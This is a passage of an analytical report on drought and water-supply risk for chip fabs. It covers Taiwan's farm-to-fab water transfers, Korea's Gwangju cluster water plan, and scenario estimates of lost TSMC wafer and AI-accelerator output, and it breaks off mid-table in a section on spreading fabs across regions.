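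The suggestion that an Arizona fab could affect irrigation in neighbouring states also has to be weighed against the amounts of water involved. TSMC's three planned Phoenix fabs would together need about 19,000 acre-feet a year without the new recycling plant, and Arizona's cut from the Colorado River in 2027 is 40 times that. The model could help find basins where a new fab would compete directly with farms, but it can't be used to decide who should give way or what they should get in return.

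### Signs that a settlement will last

Giving farmers earlier notice is the cheapest way to improve these schemes. Rice farmers commit money before transplanting, when they order seedlings and book machinery. The Irrigation Agency knew by 23 February that the drought was serious. If it had offered NT$160,000 a hectare that week, farmers could have decided before spending anything, though the agency would have lost the planted crops it wanted for its trial. Comparing the announcement date with the planting date would help in judging future schemes, because a payment offered after planting has to cover the planted crop as well as the lost season.

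Rules also need to be public before the shortage. Taiwan's fabs can tell from the colour of the alert roughly what cut to expect. Farmers likewise need to know the reservoir level at which their canal gates will close, the order in which districts take their turn and the rate per hectare. The 2020 rotation scheme put most of this in writing. The Hsinchu project looked improvised because it had its own rate and the closure came one day after the meeting.

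Compensation should go to the people who bear the losses, which means registering those who farm the land, including tenants with only verbal leases, and setting aside some money for harvesting crews and mills. A surcharge on the region's tap water would be a better source of funds than the farm budget, because the fabs and households that received the water would see what it cost.

The hardest term to keep is a limit on how often the same farms give up their water. Hsinchu's farms lost irrigation for their first crop about one year in three between 2002 and 2018, and southern farmers lost theirs three years in a row after 2020. New links between irrigation systems now add 70 million tonnes a year of flexible supply, and the government says this lowers the risk for 74,500 hectares. But that is less than 1,000 tonnes a hectare, perhaps a tenth of what a rice crop needs. A rule that no canal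 district gives up its water more than, say, one season in five would keep farmers from bearing the burden of every drought. Chipmakers would also know how often they can count on that water, and how much desalination or piped supply they need for the years when they can't.

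## Judging the water at a new site

A chipmaker chooses a site years before anyone can know how severe the region's next drought will be, or whether its farmers and towns will give up water for a fab. Companies often start with a map of water stress because it lets them compare hundreds of places at once. Intel and TSMC both use Aqueduct, an atlas from the World Resources Institute.

### Two studies with different answers

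Lepawsky (2024), in *Climate change induced water stress and future semiconductor supply chain risk*, compared the locations of nearly 1,400 chip facilities with Aqueduct's water stress projections for 2030 and 2040. A basin is under high stress if people withdraw more than 40% of its renewable water, and under extremely high stress above 80%. At least 40% of existing facilities are in basins projected to be under high or extremely high stress, as are 24% to 40% of the facilities then under construction and 40% to 49% of those announced since March 2021.

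Those shares are far above the 16% of sites that SEMI found affected by scarcity.

| | Lepawsky | SEMI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2030 and 2040 | Present |
| Sites | 1,393 facilities, mostly from an industry database | 140 sites belonging to members or found in public sources |
| Kinds of site | Fabs, including some not yet built | Fabs, packaging plants, chemical and equipment factories, laboratories |
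| Measure | Withdrawals as a share of renewable water | A risk score based on rain, evaporation and changes in stored water |
| Share at risk | 40% to 44% | 16% |

The different periods probably explain little of the gap. In Lepawsky's counts, the share of facilities in the two worst classes stays between 40% and 44% in both years and under all three climate scenarios, and it is lowest in the most pessimistic scenario for 2040. If climate change were driving the share, it should rise as the scenarios get worse. The share mostly reflects the fact that chipmakers have already built in places where people use a lot of the water.

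Lepawsky and SEMI also used different measures. A basin where people withdraw half the renewable water every year is highly stressed by Lepawsky's measure, even if rain replaces all they take. SEMI used satellite readings of the Earth's gravity, which weakens slightly over a region losing groundwater, along with data on rain and evaporation. A heavily used basin with a stable water table could therefore be safe by SEMI's measure and stressed by Lepawsky's.

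SEMI's sample was also small and not random. Its 16% is about 22 sites, and the sample includes laboratories and equipment factories, which need far less water than a fab. The percentage can't be applied to the whole chip industry.

The figure for announced facilities is even weaker. The database listed 21 sites that were announced, planned or under construction, and Lepawsky added 23 more from press reports. If half of the 44 were in the "announced" group, each site would change the group's share by 4.5 percentage points. SEMI also reports in its summary that over 40% of newly announced facilities are in such basins, but this is almost certainly Lepawsky's result, which SEMI cites elsewhere, so it isn't separate evidence.

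Both studies give every site equal weight, so an old fab making simple power chips counts as much as one making AI processors. Lepawsky tried to allow for this by mapping 48 facilities with known customers, and found 25 of them in basins with high or extremely high water stress. But the customer data are from 2015 and 2018, before AI accelerators were a large part of the market.

SEMI's overall risk score can also be misleading about drought, because it averages scarcity with flooding, water quality, regulation and other risks. A site that is short of water but has little flooding can get a moderate average, and none of the 140 sites scored high overall. The scarcity score alone is more useful for judging drought risk.

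### What a stress map leaves out

Aqueduct counts only a basin's own water as its supply. Lepawsky lists this among the study's limits, and it matters a great deal in Phoenix, which gets part of its water from the Central Arizona Project canal. Because Aqueduct leaves out the canal, it makes the city look shorter of water than it is in a normal year, and it doesn't show the cuts to canal deliveries planned for 2027.

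An annual ratio can also understate stress in the dry season. Suppose a basin receives 100 million tonnes of renewable water a year and people use 30 million. Its annual stress is 30%, which Aqueduct calls medium-high. If 80% of the water arrives in the wet half of the year, as rain does in Taiwan, only 20 million tonnes arrive in the dry half, when people need 15 million. Stress in those months is 75%, and the basin depends on water its reservoirs stored in the wet season.

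That may be why Taiwan looks safer on the map than it has been. Only 19 of its 159 facilities are in basins of extremely high stress, and seven of the 19 are phases of one TSMC site, Fab 15 in Taichung. Taichung did have the strictest rationing in 2021. But most of the fabs in Hsinchu and Tainan must be outside those basins, and Hsinchu was short of water in 2026 and Tainan in 2023.

A map also shows two fabs on the same street as equally exposed, but one may be safer in a drought because it recycles far more water or buys from a utility with an older right to the river.

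Water risk can differ even between neighbouring cities. Austin, Texas, draws mainly on a river, while nearby Taylor, according to SEMI, uses both groundwater and surface water and has a higher risk of scarcity. Samsung has a fab in Austin and is building another in Taylor. SEMI's comparison is reasonable, but its source for Taylor's water supply is a planning document for Taylor County, a different place in west Texas. A company choosing a site should get details of the water supply from the utility that would provide it.

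### Weighting water use by local stress

A tonne of water taken from a dry basin does more harm than a tonne taken from a wet one. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, propose a measure that allows for this:

adjusted impact = water consumed × stress factor

The stress factor is a weighted average of the basin's stress in 2019 and its projected stress in 2030, 2050 and 2080. Later years count for less because the researchers discount them by 3% a year, as economists discount future money. This gives the four years weights of about 44%, 32%, 17% and 7%. At a 7% discount rate, 2019 would get 62% and 2080 only 1%.

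A fab consuming 10,000 tonnes of water a day in a basin with a stress factor of 0.2 would score 2,000. A fab consuming 4,000 tonnes a day where the factor is 0.9 would score 3,600, so it would have a larger impact despite using less water.

The paper reports this pattern among Intel's American fabs. A site in Oregon used the most water, but the Arizona sites had by far the highest adjusted impact. The ranking is believable, but the volumes are not safe to quote. The paper gives the Oregon site 18.2 billion litres a year, nearly twice the 9.6 billion it gives for Intel's consumption worldwide. The Oregon figure may include water that power stations evaporate to generate the fab's electricity, which the method also counts. The paper also places Ronler Acres, an Intel campus in Oregon, in New Mexico.

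The measure helps a company find where saving water would do the most good, but it does not show whether a fab would keep running in a drought. A fab that consumes little water gets a low score even in a desert, yet it could lose its whole supply if its utility ran out.

### South Korea's planned south-western cluster

A plan that South Korea's government announced in June 2026 shows what to check besides the map. Samsung and SK hynix have each committed to building two fabs in the south-west, around the city of Gwangju and in South Jeolla Province. *South Korea's Gwangju chip hub faces looming water crunch* (Chiang, 2026) says they would be memory fabs. The government values the cluster at 800 trillion won.

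The government plans to supply the cluster with 650,000 tonnes of water a day, according to *Drought risk missing in water supply plan for new chip cluster* (Nam, 2026). Planners usually assume that each fab needs 150,000 to 200,000 tonnes a day, so four fabs would need 600,000 to 800,000. The plan covers the low end of that range but is 150,000 tonnes short of the high end.

The margin may be thinner than that. The climate ministry says the 650,000 tonnes must also serve suppliers that move into the cluster (김, 2026, *정부, ‘호남 반도체 산단’ 용수 확보 세부방안 공개…“동복댐 30만톤·장흥댐 10만톤 등 확보”*). Industry officials told Nam that tens of thousands of new residents would also add to demand. But 150,000 tonnes a day is a generous allowance for one fab, and the four fabs are unlikely to reach full output at the same time.

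The water is to come from five dams. 황 (2026), in *반도체 공장에 보낼 물, 댐에서만 찾을 수 있나*, points out that the government adds together water at very different stages of readiness:

| Source | Tonnes a day | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Dongbok dam, spare water | 50,000 | A pipeline to the site |
| Dongbok dam, extra storage | 250,000 | Builders raise the dam |
| Juam dam, spare water | 50,000 | A pipeline to the site |
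| Jangheung dam, spare water | 100,000 | A pipeline to the site |
| Boseong River dam | 100,000 | The operator gives up water it now uses for hydropower |
| Naju dam | 100,000 | Farmers get river water instead |
| **Total** | **650,000** | |

Existing dams have only 200,000 tonnes of spare water a day, enough for one large fab. Another 200,000 tonnes a day has to come from other users, and the largest single amount depends on building a taller dam at Dongbok. A taller dam can store more water but does not increase rainfall. Dongbok is also upstream of Juam, so in a dry year some of the water held back by the taller dam would otherwise have reached the Juam reservoir.

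The Naju reservoir now irrigates farmland along the lower Yeongsan River. The government wants to irrigate those fields with water pumped from the river instead. This would save 210,000 tonnes of reservoir water a day, of which the cluster would get 100,000. The farmers would need new pumping stations and pipes, working in time for the growing season. River water is also less reliable than stored water in a drought, because the river falls first. The ministry has promised to consult the farmers. A guarantee of some reservoir water in dry years would help them more than new pumps alone.

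The exchange does make sense in terms of water quality. 서울신문's *버려지는 물 모으면 하루 100만t 확보…반도체용 '초순수' 정비 시스템 필수적* (2026) explains that fabs cannot easily use plain river water because they must turn it into ultrapure water. Rice tolerates river water much better.

### What a severe drought would do to the plan

At 650,000 tonnes a day, the cluster would take about 237 million tonnes a year, one and a half times the 158 million tonnes that all of Samsung's Korean sites withdrew in 2025, according to the company's regional water-use figures.

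The government's water plan for 2021–2030 projects that a once-in-50-years drought would leave the Yeongsan and Seomjin river basins, which supply the region, 78.4 million tonnes short over the year, Nam reports. The cluster's yearly demand is three times that shortfall. The Han River basin around Seoul would be short by 82.9 million tonnes in such a drought, but it covers more than two and a half times the area.

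The water plan is older than the cluster, so its shortfall figure almost certainly leaves out the cluster's demand. Adding the two would give a shortage of about 316 million tonnes, but this is an upper limit, because some of the cluster's water would come from spare supply or from water now used for farming and hydropower. A better estimate would need the amount each dam could still deliver in such a drought, but the reported figures are single daily amounts, with none for a drought year.

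A drought with a one-in-50 chance each year has about a 45% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, a normal working life for a fab.

Officials in Gwangju and South Jeolla came close to limiting residents' water use in the drought of 2022–23, when part of the Dongbok reservoir's bed dried out. The Yeosu industrial complex, also in South Jeolla, has had trouble supplying its factories with water during a drought, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Good Is an Industrial Complex Without Water*.

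The government's best argument is the size of its reservoirs. The climate minister said that seven dams in the two basins can store about 1.5 billion tonnes of water, Herald Business reported. They can supply 3.37 million tonnes a day to homes, factories, farms and rivers (김, 2026, *'호남 반도체 물 부족' 논란에⋯기후장관 "하루 100만톤 확보 가능"*). Full reservoirs would last nearly 15 months at that rate without rain, compared with three and a half months for Taiwan's Shimen reservoir. One failed rainy season would probably not stop the fabs, but two in a row could.

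President Lee Jae-myung has also argued that Samsung and SK hynix would not plan huge fabs in a place without water. This is somewhat reassuring, but according to Nam, the ministry published its plan partly because chip companies were worried.

### The emergency supply and the missing rule

The ministry says that further adjustments could provide another 410,000 tonnes a day in an emergency. Over about 190 days, that would equal the whole 78.4 million tonne shortfall. But the 410,000 appears to be what remains of the roughly 1.06 million tonnes a day that the ministry says it can find in the whole region, and part of it is probably the other 110,000 tonnes a day saved at Naju. The emergency supply would help if a pipe burst or one dam failed, but in a regional drought it would shrink along with the main supply.

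Environmental groups want the government to say in advance how it would share water when there is too little for everyone. The Korean Federation for Environmental Movement argues that deciding who gets water is a separate question from finding it, and that residents, farmers and local governments should have a part in that decision. An industry official told Nam that factories could not come first if people lacked drinking water, and asked for a contingency plan.

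South Korea's drought rules do not settle this, because they give homes and industry equal priority. They also apply to multipurpose dams such as Juam, while Naju is a farm reservoir and the Boseong River dam generates power. A useful rule would state what percentage of its water each group loses at given reservoir levels, so that the fabs could plan storage and recycling to match.

The rule would also have to cover two river basins. Dongbok, Juam and the Boseong River dam are in the Seomjin basin and would provide 450,000 of the 650,000 tonnes, while Gwangju is in the Yeongsan basin. *호남 반도체산단에 물 공급 제대로 될까 우려* (반, 2026) reports that the National Assembly Research Service doubts the dams can supply the cluster reliably and says the government must resolve the water dispute between the two basins.

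### Recycling and the timetable

More recycling could save as much water as the largest dam project would add. Samsung's Korean sites reused 109 million tonnes of water in 2025, about 41% of their gross use, compared with 68% at TSMC. If the cluster's withdrawal of 650,000 tonnes a day is based on Samsung's rate, matching TSMC's would cut it to about 350,000. The saving of about 300,000 tonnes a day is more than raising the Dongbok dam would add. This comparison is rough, and planners may already have allowed for more recycling, but the possible saving is a good reason to settle the recycling rate before the size of the dam.

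*Gwangju Metropolitan City Welcomes Approval of Exemption from Feasibility Study* (Hwang, 2026) reports that on 25 August the State Council, South Korea's cabinet, exempted the water project from a preliminary feasibility study and approved support worth 6 trillion won. The exemption saves time but removes a chance for outsiders to check the drought figures. Money Today's *Five new dams to be built in Yeoncheon and other areas* (2026) reports that in the same month the government proposed five new dams with a combined capacity of 130 million tonnes, partly to supply the south-western fabs. Not all of the dams would help the fabs, since Yeoncheon is near the border with North Korea, far from the south-west.

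By October the government had not yet agreed on the supply method and schedule with the companies, 황 reports. The Yongin cluster near Seoul is further along. The main supply project there is due to deliver 310,000 tonnes a day from May 2029, 20 months earlier than first planned, and another 760,000 from July 2034. A delay to its intakes, pipes, power supply or treatment works could hold up the whole system.

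### A checklist, in order of weight

1. **What can the sources deliver in the worst drought on record?** Count only dams, pipes and plants that already work. Ask the utility for the yield of each source in that drought, and treat an average or a storage capacity as no answer.
2. **Whose water do the authorities cut before the fab's, and how much do those users have left to give?** Look for a written rule with reservoir levels and percentages.
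3. **Can a second source reach the fab?** It should depend on different rain, or on none, and the pipe must already connect to the site. Reclaimed water counts if the sewage works would still receive enough sewage during rationing.
4. **How much must the fab withdraw on a hot day at full output?** Use the recycling equipment already installed. Then ask what the fab would need from the utility if that equipment failed.
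5. **Will the water arrive before the machines do?** Compare the completion dates for the pipes and treatment works with the date of the first wafers, and add a year or two to any project that has not broken ground.
6. **Who can refuse?** Check for permits like the one Yeoju withheld from SK hynix, and for farmers who have already lost water without a fair price.
7. **Which class is the basin in on a stress map?** This helps to narrow a long list of places. Once the other six answers are in, it should rarely change the decision.

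## How much AI chip output a drought could cost

Even a site that passes every one of those checks can lose part of its water in a bad enough year. A 15% cut in water doesn't mean 15% fewer accelerators, because the fab can save and replace some of the water, and buyers of AI chips can often take production from other customers. The estimate has three steps:

- shortfall = cut in supply − savings − replacement water
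- missing wafers = total shortfall ÷ water saved by each wafer the fab doesn't make
- finished accelerators = whatever the scarcest of processors, high-bandwidth memory and packaging allows

### From missing water to missing wafers

A fab that makes fewer wafers still needs water to cool its clean rooms and clean its exhaust air. Evaporation and other losses, mostly from cooling, accounted for about 35% of the water TSMC withdrew in 2025. If a third of a fab's water intake doesn't depend on output, a 1% water shortage would force it to make 1.5% fewer wafers. TSMC takes in about 10 tonnes of water per wafer on average, but under this assumption it would save only about 6.7 tonnes for each wafer it didn't make.

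Cutting wafer starts saves water slowly, because a wafer uses its water layer by layer. Engineers often allow one to one and a half days per layer, so a chip with 80 layers spends about three to four months in the fab. Suppose the line takes 90 days and the fab cuts its starts by 20% on the day a restriction begins. After 30 days only the first third of the line has fewer wafers in it, so the fab uses about 7% less water for its wafers. The saving reaches the full 20% on day 90, a month after a two-month restriction would have ended.

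A fab that must save water at once therefore has to slow the whole line, holding wafers at steps where they can safely wait, and its output of finished wafers falls within days. A fab that acts early can avoid this by starting fewer wafers. Taiwan's alert system helps because officials compare water supply with demand about three months ahead, which is roughly how long a wafer takes to pass through the line. Packaging and testing add several more weeks, so if a fab started fewer wafers in March, its customers would probably receive fewer accelerators from about July.

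TSMC's own stocks would fill little of the gap, because a foundry makes chips to order and most of its inventory is normally wafers still in production. TSMC reported parent-company inventories of NT$252 billion at the end of 2025, down from NT$271 billion a year earlier. TSMC's *台积电2025年第四季度及全年业绩报告* (2026) gives a gross margin of 59.9% on revenue of NT$3,809 billion, so the group's cost of sales was about NT$1,527 billion. The inventory equals roughly 60 days of that cost. Stocks of finished processors that chip designers have already bought, and that are waiting for memory or packaging, are more useful.

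### Three cuts in Tainan

Tainan is the best site to test, since TSMC makes most of its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips there, including processors for AI. The estimate assumes that:

- The fabs take in 120,000 tonnes of tap water and 62,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day, as in 2025.
- The restriction applies only to tap water.
- The fabs can save 7% of their tap water without losing output, the limit that the Water Resources Agency gave in 2026.
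- In the two larger cuts, trucks bring 2,000 tonnes a day. Wccftech's *TSMC (NYSE: TSM) Hometown Hsinchu Faces Possible Water Rationing* reported more than 100 deliveries a day in 2021, apparently of 20 tonnes each.
- The fabs keep their storage tanks full in case the supply fails suddenly.
- Tainan makes 44% of TSMC's output, the same as its share of the company's water.

| | 7% cut | 15% cut for two months | 30% cut for three months |
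|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water lost, tonnes a day | 8,400 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Saved | 8,400 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Trucked in | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 7,600 | 25,600 |
| Shortfall as a share of all intake | 0 | 4.2% | 14% |
| Wafer output lost during the cut | 0 | 6.3% | 21% |
| Share of Tainan's yearly output | 0 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Share of TSMC's yearly output | 0 | 0.5% | 2.3% |

The estimate assumes that the 7% cut, which matches what happened in Hsinchu and Taichung in 2026, would not reduce output. At TSMC's average water use, the 15% cut would reduce output by about 70,000 wafers and the 30% cut by about 350,000. TSMC could not easily make up the lost wafers afterwards. In January 2026 it was already speeding up its American expansion to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan.

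The result for the 15% cut is probably too pessimistic. Fabs in Taichung worked under a cut of that size for nearly eight weeks in 2021, and TSMC reported no lost output. To avoid losing output under the same cut, fabs in Tainan would need another 7,600 tonnes of water a day from wells or trucks. If it all came by truck, that would be 380 truckloads a day on top of the assumed 100.

Replacement water matters even more in the 30% cut. TSMC's 2025 *Climate and Nature Report* describes an emergency plan in which trucks and other sources provide up to 20% of a fab's water during restrictions. If the plan worked in full at Tainan, it would supply 24,000 tonnes a day, and the fabs would lose only about 3% of their wafer output, or 0.3% of TSMC's yearly total. But if trucks carried all of that water, one would have to arrive every 72 seconds for three months. Wells and other sources would therefore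 have to provide most of it, in a region where every other user was also short.

Reclaimed water already limits the losses in Tainan. If all 182,000 tonnes a day came from the tap, the 30% cut would stop 33% of wafer output instead of 21%. In 2025, Hsinchu's fabs used 98,000 tonnes of tap water a day and no reclaimed water. Under the same assumptions, they would lose 9% of their output in the 15% cut and 31% in the 30% cut. Hsinchu uses about 24% of TSMC's water, so the company would lose about 0.35% of its yearly output in the 15% cut and 1.9% in the 30% cut.

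### From missing wafers to missing accelerators

Losing logic wafers reduces the supply of accelerators only if processors are, or become, the scarcest part. Suppose that in one month there are enough processors for 115 accelerators, enough packaging for 105 and enough memory for 100, so manufacturers can finish 100. If a drought removes 10% of the processors, there are still enough for 103, and output stays at 100. If it removes 21%, there are enough for only about 91, and output falls by 9%. If it removes 10% of the memory, output falls by 10%.

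Margins change from quarter to quarter and chip designers rarely publish their inventories, so an upper limit is easier to estimate. At the end of 2025, TSMC's CoWoS lines could process about 70,000 packaging wafers a month. If each wafer carries 15 accelerators, that is about a million accelerators a month. If each accelerator has two processors and a logic wafer yields 40 good processors, TSMC would need to supply about 52,000 logic wafers a month.

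If all of those came from Tainan, and AI processors lost the same share as everything else, the 15% cut would reduce production by about 130,000 accelerators and the 30% cut by about 660,000. Those are about 1% and 5% of a year's production at the end-2025 rate. The losses would be larger in 2026, because packaging capacity has grown quickly, and smaller if designers have processors in stock or if Arizona makes some of them.

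Water shortages at packaging plants would be a more direct threat, because accelerators take nearly all of the CoWoS supply. Packaging needs much less water, though, because a packaging wafer goes through far fewer patterning steps than a processor wafer. If each packaging wafer takes 2 tonnes of water, a plant handling 30,000 wafers a month needs 2,000 tonnes a day, and 30 truckloads a day could replace a 30% cut.

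TSMC's packaging plants also depend on several water systems. One of the plants is in Taoyuan (Alliance for Water Stewardship, 2025), and the city's Shimen reservoir also supplies Hsinchu in a drought. A severe shortage at Shimen could therefore affect packaging in Taoyuan and processor production in Hsinchu at the same time.

### Protecting AI chips first

In a water shortage, TSMC could cut older products first and keep making AI processors. The rules sometimes allow this, since a percentage cut may apply to a whole science park. TSMC would still need pipes to move the water between its buildings.

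Older wafers have fewer layers than advanced ones, so cancelling one saves less water. TSMC measures its water use per mask layer for this reason. At the company's 2025 average, with a third of water use fixed regardless of output, each layer it doesn't make saves about 100 litres. Cancelling an older wafer with 40 layers would save 4 tonnes, and cancelling an advanced one with 80 layers would save 8. TSMC would have to cancel two older wafers to free enough water for one advanced wafer.

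TSMC still loses less in sales by cutting older products. If an older wafer sells for US$3,000 and an advanced one for US$18,000, the company gives up US$750 of sales for each tonne of water it saves by cutting older products, and US$2,250 by cutting advanced ones. The table assumes those prices and that half of Tainan's water goes to each kind.

| | 15% cut for two months | 30% cut for three months |
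|---|---|---|
| **Cut spread evenly** | | |
| AI processors lost, share of a year's output | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Older wafers lost during the cut | 6% | 21% |
| TSMC's yearly revenue lost | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| **Older products cut first** | | |
| AI processors lost | None | None |
| Older wafers lost during the cut | 13% | 42% |
| TSMC's yearly revenue lost | 0.2% | 1.2% |

If TSMC cut only advanced wafers, the 30% cut would cost it about 3.5% of its revenue. The company also has a strong commercial reason to protect AI chips, because processors for AI and high-performance computing brought in 58% of its 2025 revenue, according to 3DTested's *TSMC 'very nervous' about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*. That category includes processors for servers and PCs as well as accelerators.

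Makers of cars, appliances and industrial equipment would take the loss instead. Losing two fifths of the wafers from Tainan's older lines for three months would cause them serious trouble, and they have the support of governments. The United States, Germany and Japan relied on Taiwan for car chips during the 2021 drought (The Diplomat, 2024). TSMC might therefore protect AI processors only partly, or take some of the wafers from phone chips on its newest lines. The four leading AI chip designers buy only about 11% of leading-edge logic, so phone and PC chips could absorb AI's entire share of the loss. Any switch would take about three months to reach customers because it starts with new wafers.

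### What TSMC and S&P expect

TSMC estimated in 2021 that a once-in-ten-years drought could cut its annual revenue by an average of 0.7% to 1.1%, according to the Taipei Times. That would be NT$27 billion to NT$42 billion of its 2025 revenue. A 15% cut in Tainan would have to last three to five months to cost that much.

TSMC published the estimate a few months after western Taiwan's driest year in a century, in which the company reported no lost output, so a milder, once-a-decade drought should cost less than 1%. TSMC may have estimated the loss without accounting for water trucks, wells and other emergency measures. The newspaper's wording is also unclear about whether the percentage is the loss in a drought year or the annual average over a decade. If it is the average, one drought would cost 7% to 11% of a year's revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of reported losses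 in 2021.

The same document measured drought by the longest run of days without rain, which was 40 days in Hsinchu, 52 in Taichung and 62 in Tainan between 1986 and 2005. TSMC projected that these runs would lengthen by 11% to 14%, or about six or seven days, by the end of the century. That measure is a poor guide to the danger to fabs. Reservoirs ran low in 2021 because a whole wet season had failed, and a region can have a disastrous year even if it never goes 62 days without rain.

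TSMC's newest *Climate and Nature Report* estimates the potential impact of drought at less than 1% of revenue, compared with about 1% for the cost of reaching net-zero emissions. The company assessed 30 of its fabs and its main suppliers under low-emissions and very high-emissions scenarios. It found that drought was its most significant physical risk, concentrated in Chiayi, Tainan, Kaohsiung and Arizona. Suppliers of indirect raw materials, which the Tainan scenarios above leave out, were the most exposed. A fab with plenty of water could still lose output if a drought stopped production at one of these suppliers.

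Hsinchu isn't on TSMC's list, even though it was short of water in 2026 and TSMC takes 14.8% of the region's supply. The list probably reflects how severe future droughts will be in each place, not how much a fab depends on a shared reservoir. The 1% figure is also a ceiling, though investors sometimes treat it as an estimate. GIST Impact's *Is your portfolio “water-proof”?* uses a similar ceiling from TSMC's 2023 disclosures to calculate a possible loss of up to US$1.2 billion a year.

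S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, published a case study of TSMC in February 2024. Hedge Fund Alpha's *TSMC And Water* reproduces its main findings. S&P expected that water shortages would not meaningfully affect TSMC's operations until early 2027. But if the company managed its water supply badly, its 2030 output could be up to 10% below S&P's forecast.

That 10% comes as much from lost growth as from drought. S&P assumed that the industry's water use would rise by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, as companies add capacity and make more complex chips. A company that couldn't secure enough new water might be unable to run its new fabs at full output. In the Tainan example, a 30% cut would reduce TSMC's output by 9% only if it lasted a whole year and trucks delivered just 100 loads a day.

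SEMI cites a much larger S&P projection that water-related risks could cost the world's largest information technology companies up to US$24 billion a year by 2050. That figure covers a whole sector and includes flooding, so it cannot be used to judge how a drought would affect AI chips.

### Effects beyond the fab

The scenarios and company estimates cover only direct losses. Hakala and Pietarila, in the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Water insecurity in semiconductor supply chains* (2026), published on 3 December, separate the effects of water problems into three orders:

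- **First order:** direct damage to production and infrastructure.
- **Second order:** social and political tension.
- **Third order:** wider economic, security and geopolitical consequences, including in other countries.

Taiwan's farmers might resist the next irrigation stoppage because of how the government treated them in the last one. The fabs would then lose their largest source of replacement water, and a 15% cut could become a 30% cut. Even a fairly small loss of chips could have wider effects. Lepawsky notes that customers of the most advanced fabs cannot easily switch suppliers, so a problem at one site can spread through global supply chains. Advisor Perspectives' *Can Semiconductor Makers Navigate Rising Water Risks?* points out that AI chip designers such as Nvidia own no fabs and use little water themselves, but carry this risk through their manufacturers.

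Hakala and Pietarila use Taiwan's 2021 drought as an example of local water problems interrupting the world's chip supply. The example is weak, because TSMC and Taiwan's economics ministry both reported uninterrupted production. The drought is better evidence of second-order effects, since farmers lost their crops while the fabs kept running.

### Earthquakes and power cuts

Earthquakes have cost TSMC more than droughts have. After insurance, TSMC recorded earthquake losses of about NT$3 billion in the second quarter of 2024 and NT$5.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, for damage to wafers, buildings and machines. These losses were about 0.10% of its 2024 revenue and 0.14% of its 2025 revenue. Chen and Chen, in *TSMC's secret behind countering quake risks*, report only minor losses from an earthquake near Yilan on 27 December 2025 and credit the protections TSMC introduced after a major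 earthquake in 1999.

Power failures have also interrupted TSMC's operations, though the company does not list a cost for each. In August 2017, a contractor's error closed two gas valves at a power plant in northern Taiwan for two minutes. Six generators shut down, 6.68 million households lost power, and more than 150 companies in industrial parks and export zones lost at least NT$100 million. A longer outage did far more damage in February 2021, when a winter storm cut power to three chip plants in Austin, Texas, and set back their supply by several months.

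| Hazard | Usual warning | What protects a TSMC fab | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds | Anchored and cushioned machines | NT$8.3 billion lost in two events |
| Power failure | None | Generators for over 30% of capacity | Some interruptions |
| Drought | Weeks to months | Savings, two days of water in tanks, trucks, wells | No lost output reported |

Warning time partly explains the gap in the record. A voltage dip can ruin a process step before anyone reacts, while a fab facing a drought has weeks to find water trucks and reschedule its wafers.

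If TSMC's 2021 estimate is right, average yearly losses from drought and earthquakes are closer than the record suggests. At 2025 revenue, a drought that costs 0.7% to 1.1% of revenue once in ten years would average NT$2.7 billion to NT$4.2 billion a year. The two earthquake charges averaged about NT$4.2 billion a year over 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the drought figure is lost revenue, the earthquake figure is damage after insurance, and two years is a short period for averaging earthquake losses.

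A severe drought could still cost more than a typical earthquake. The 30% cut in Tainan, spread evenly, would reduce revenue by about NT$88 billion. Even if TSMC avoided all the costs of making the lost wafers, it would lose about NT$53 billion of gross profit, ten times the charge for the early 2025 earthquakes. Water is therefore a smaller risk than earthquakes and power for frequent small losses, but one of the largest for a rare loss that lasts several months.

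### Contamination and pipe failures

Unlike a drought, a broken water main can cut off a fab's supply without warning. According to TSMC's climate report, each of its fabs keeps two days' supply in backup tanks, while many fabs store only a few hours' worth. A TSMC fab can therefore keep running if the utility repairs the main within two days. The tanks could also carry a fab through two-day shutoffs like those Taichung's homes had in 2021, but only if the fab could refill them in the five days between shutoffs, which would take a flow 40% above normal.

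If a longer failure cut off all tap water to Hsinchu's fabs for five days, they would run on their tanks for two days, stop for three, and then perhaps average half their normal output for a week while engineers checked the machines. They would lose 6.5 days of production, or about 0.4% of TSMC's yearly output, which is slightly more than they would lose in a 15% cut lasting two months. A complete five-day loss of water is unlikely at a site with several mains, and the two days on tanks would be enough time to move many wafers to a safe stage.

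Contamination is harder to contain because the fab may not notice it at first, especially if a contaminant such as urea barely changes the water's electrical resistance. SEMI counts declining water quality and failing infrastructure as water risks alongside scarcity, and a drought can make both worse. TSMC lists low water in the dry season, reservoir pollution that feeds algae, and high particle levels among the things that can strain its treatment systems.

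A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month on a 90-day line has about 90,000 wafers in process, and each moves forward by about one layer a day. If contaminated water reached the rinsing baths for six hours, it would touch at least 20,000 of them. Not all would be ruined, but if half were, the fab would lose ten days of output. The tanks would not help if they had already filled with contaminated water.

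TSMC had a similar loss in January 2019, when a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that fabs use for patterning, damaged wafers at its Fab 14B in Tainan. The company said that scrapping them would reduce its revenue for that quarter by about US$550 million, or about 1.6% of its revenue for the year. It expected to make up the sales in the next quarter, but it would struggle to do that today because its lines are full.

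Contaminated water would do the most damage to AI chip output at a packaging plant, where workers rinse wafers that already carry finished processors and memory. If each packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory apiece, ruining 1,000 wafers would destroy 120,000 stacks, and memory makers have almost no spare capacity to replace them.

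## Spreading fabs across regions, and water in a war or blockade

Making the same chips elsewhere is one defence against drought in Taiwan. The United States, Japan and Germany have all subsidised TSMC fabs partly to make chip supply more secure, though they were more concerned about war than drought. How far the new fabs protect the supply of AI chips from drought depends on whether Taiwan and the new sites have dry years at the same time, whether the sites make the same chips, and whether customers can move their orders.

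### A probability example

Suppose each region has a one-in-ten chance of a severe drought in any year, and a drought cuts its factories' output to 80% of normal for that year. These figures are far worse than the Tainan scenarios, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Arrangement | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing 20% of accelerators | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
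| One region makes everything | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
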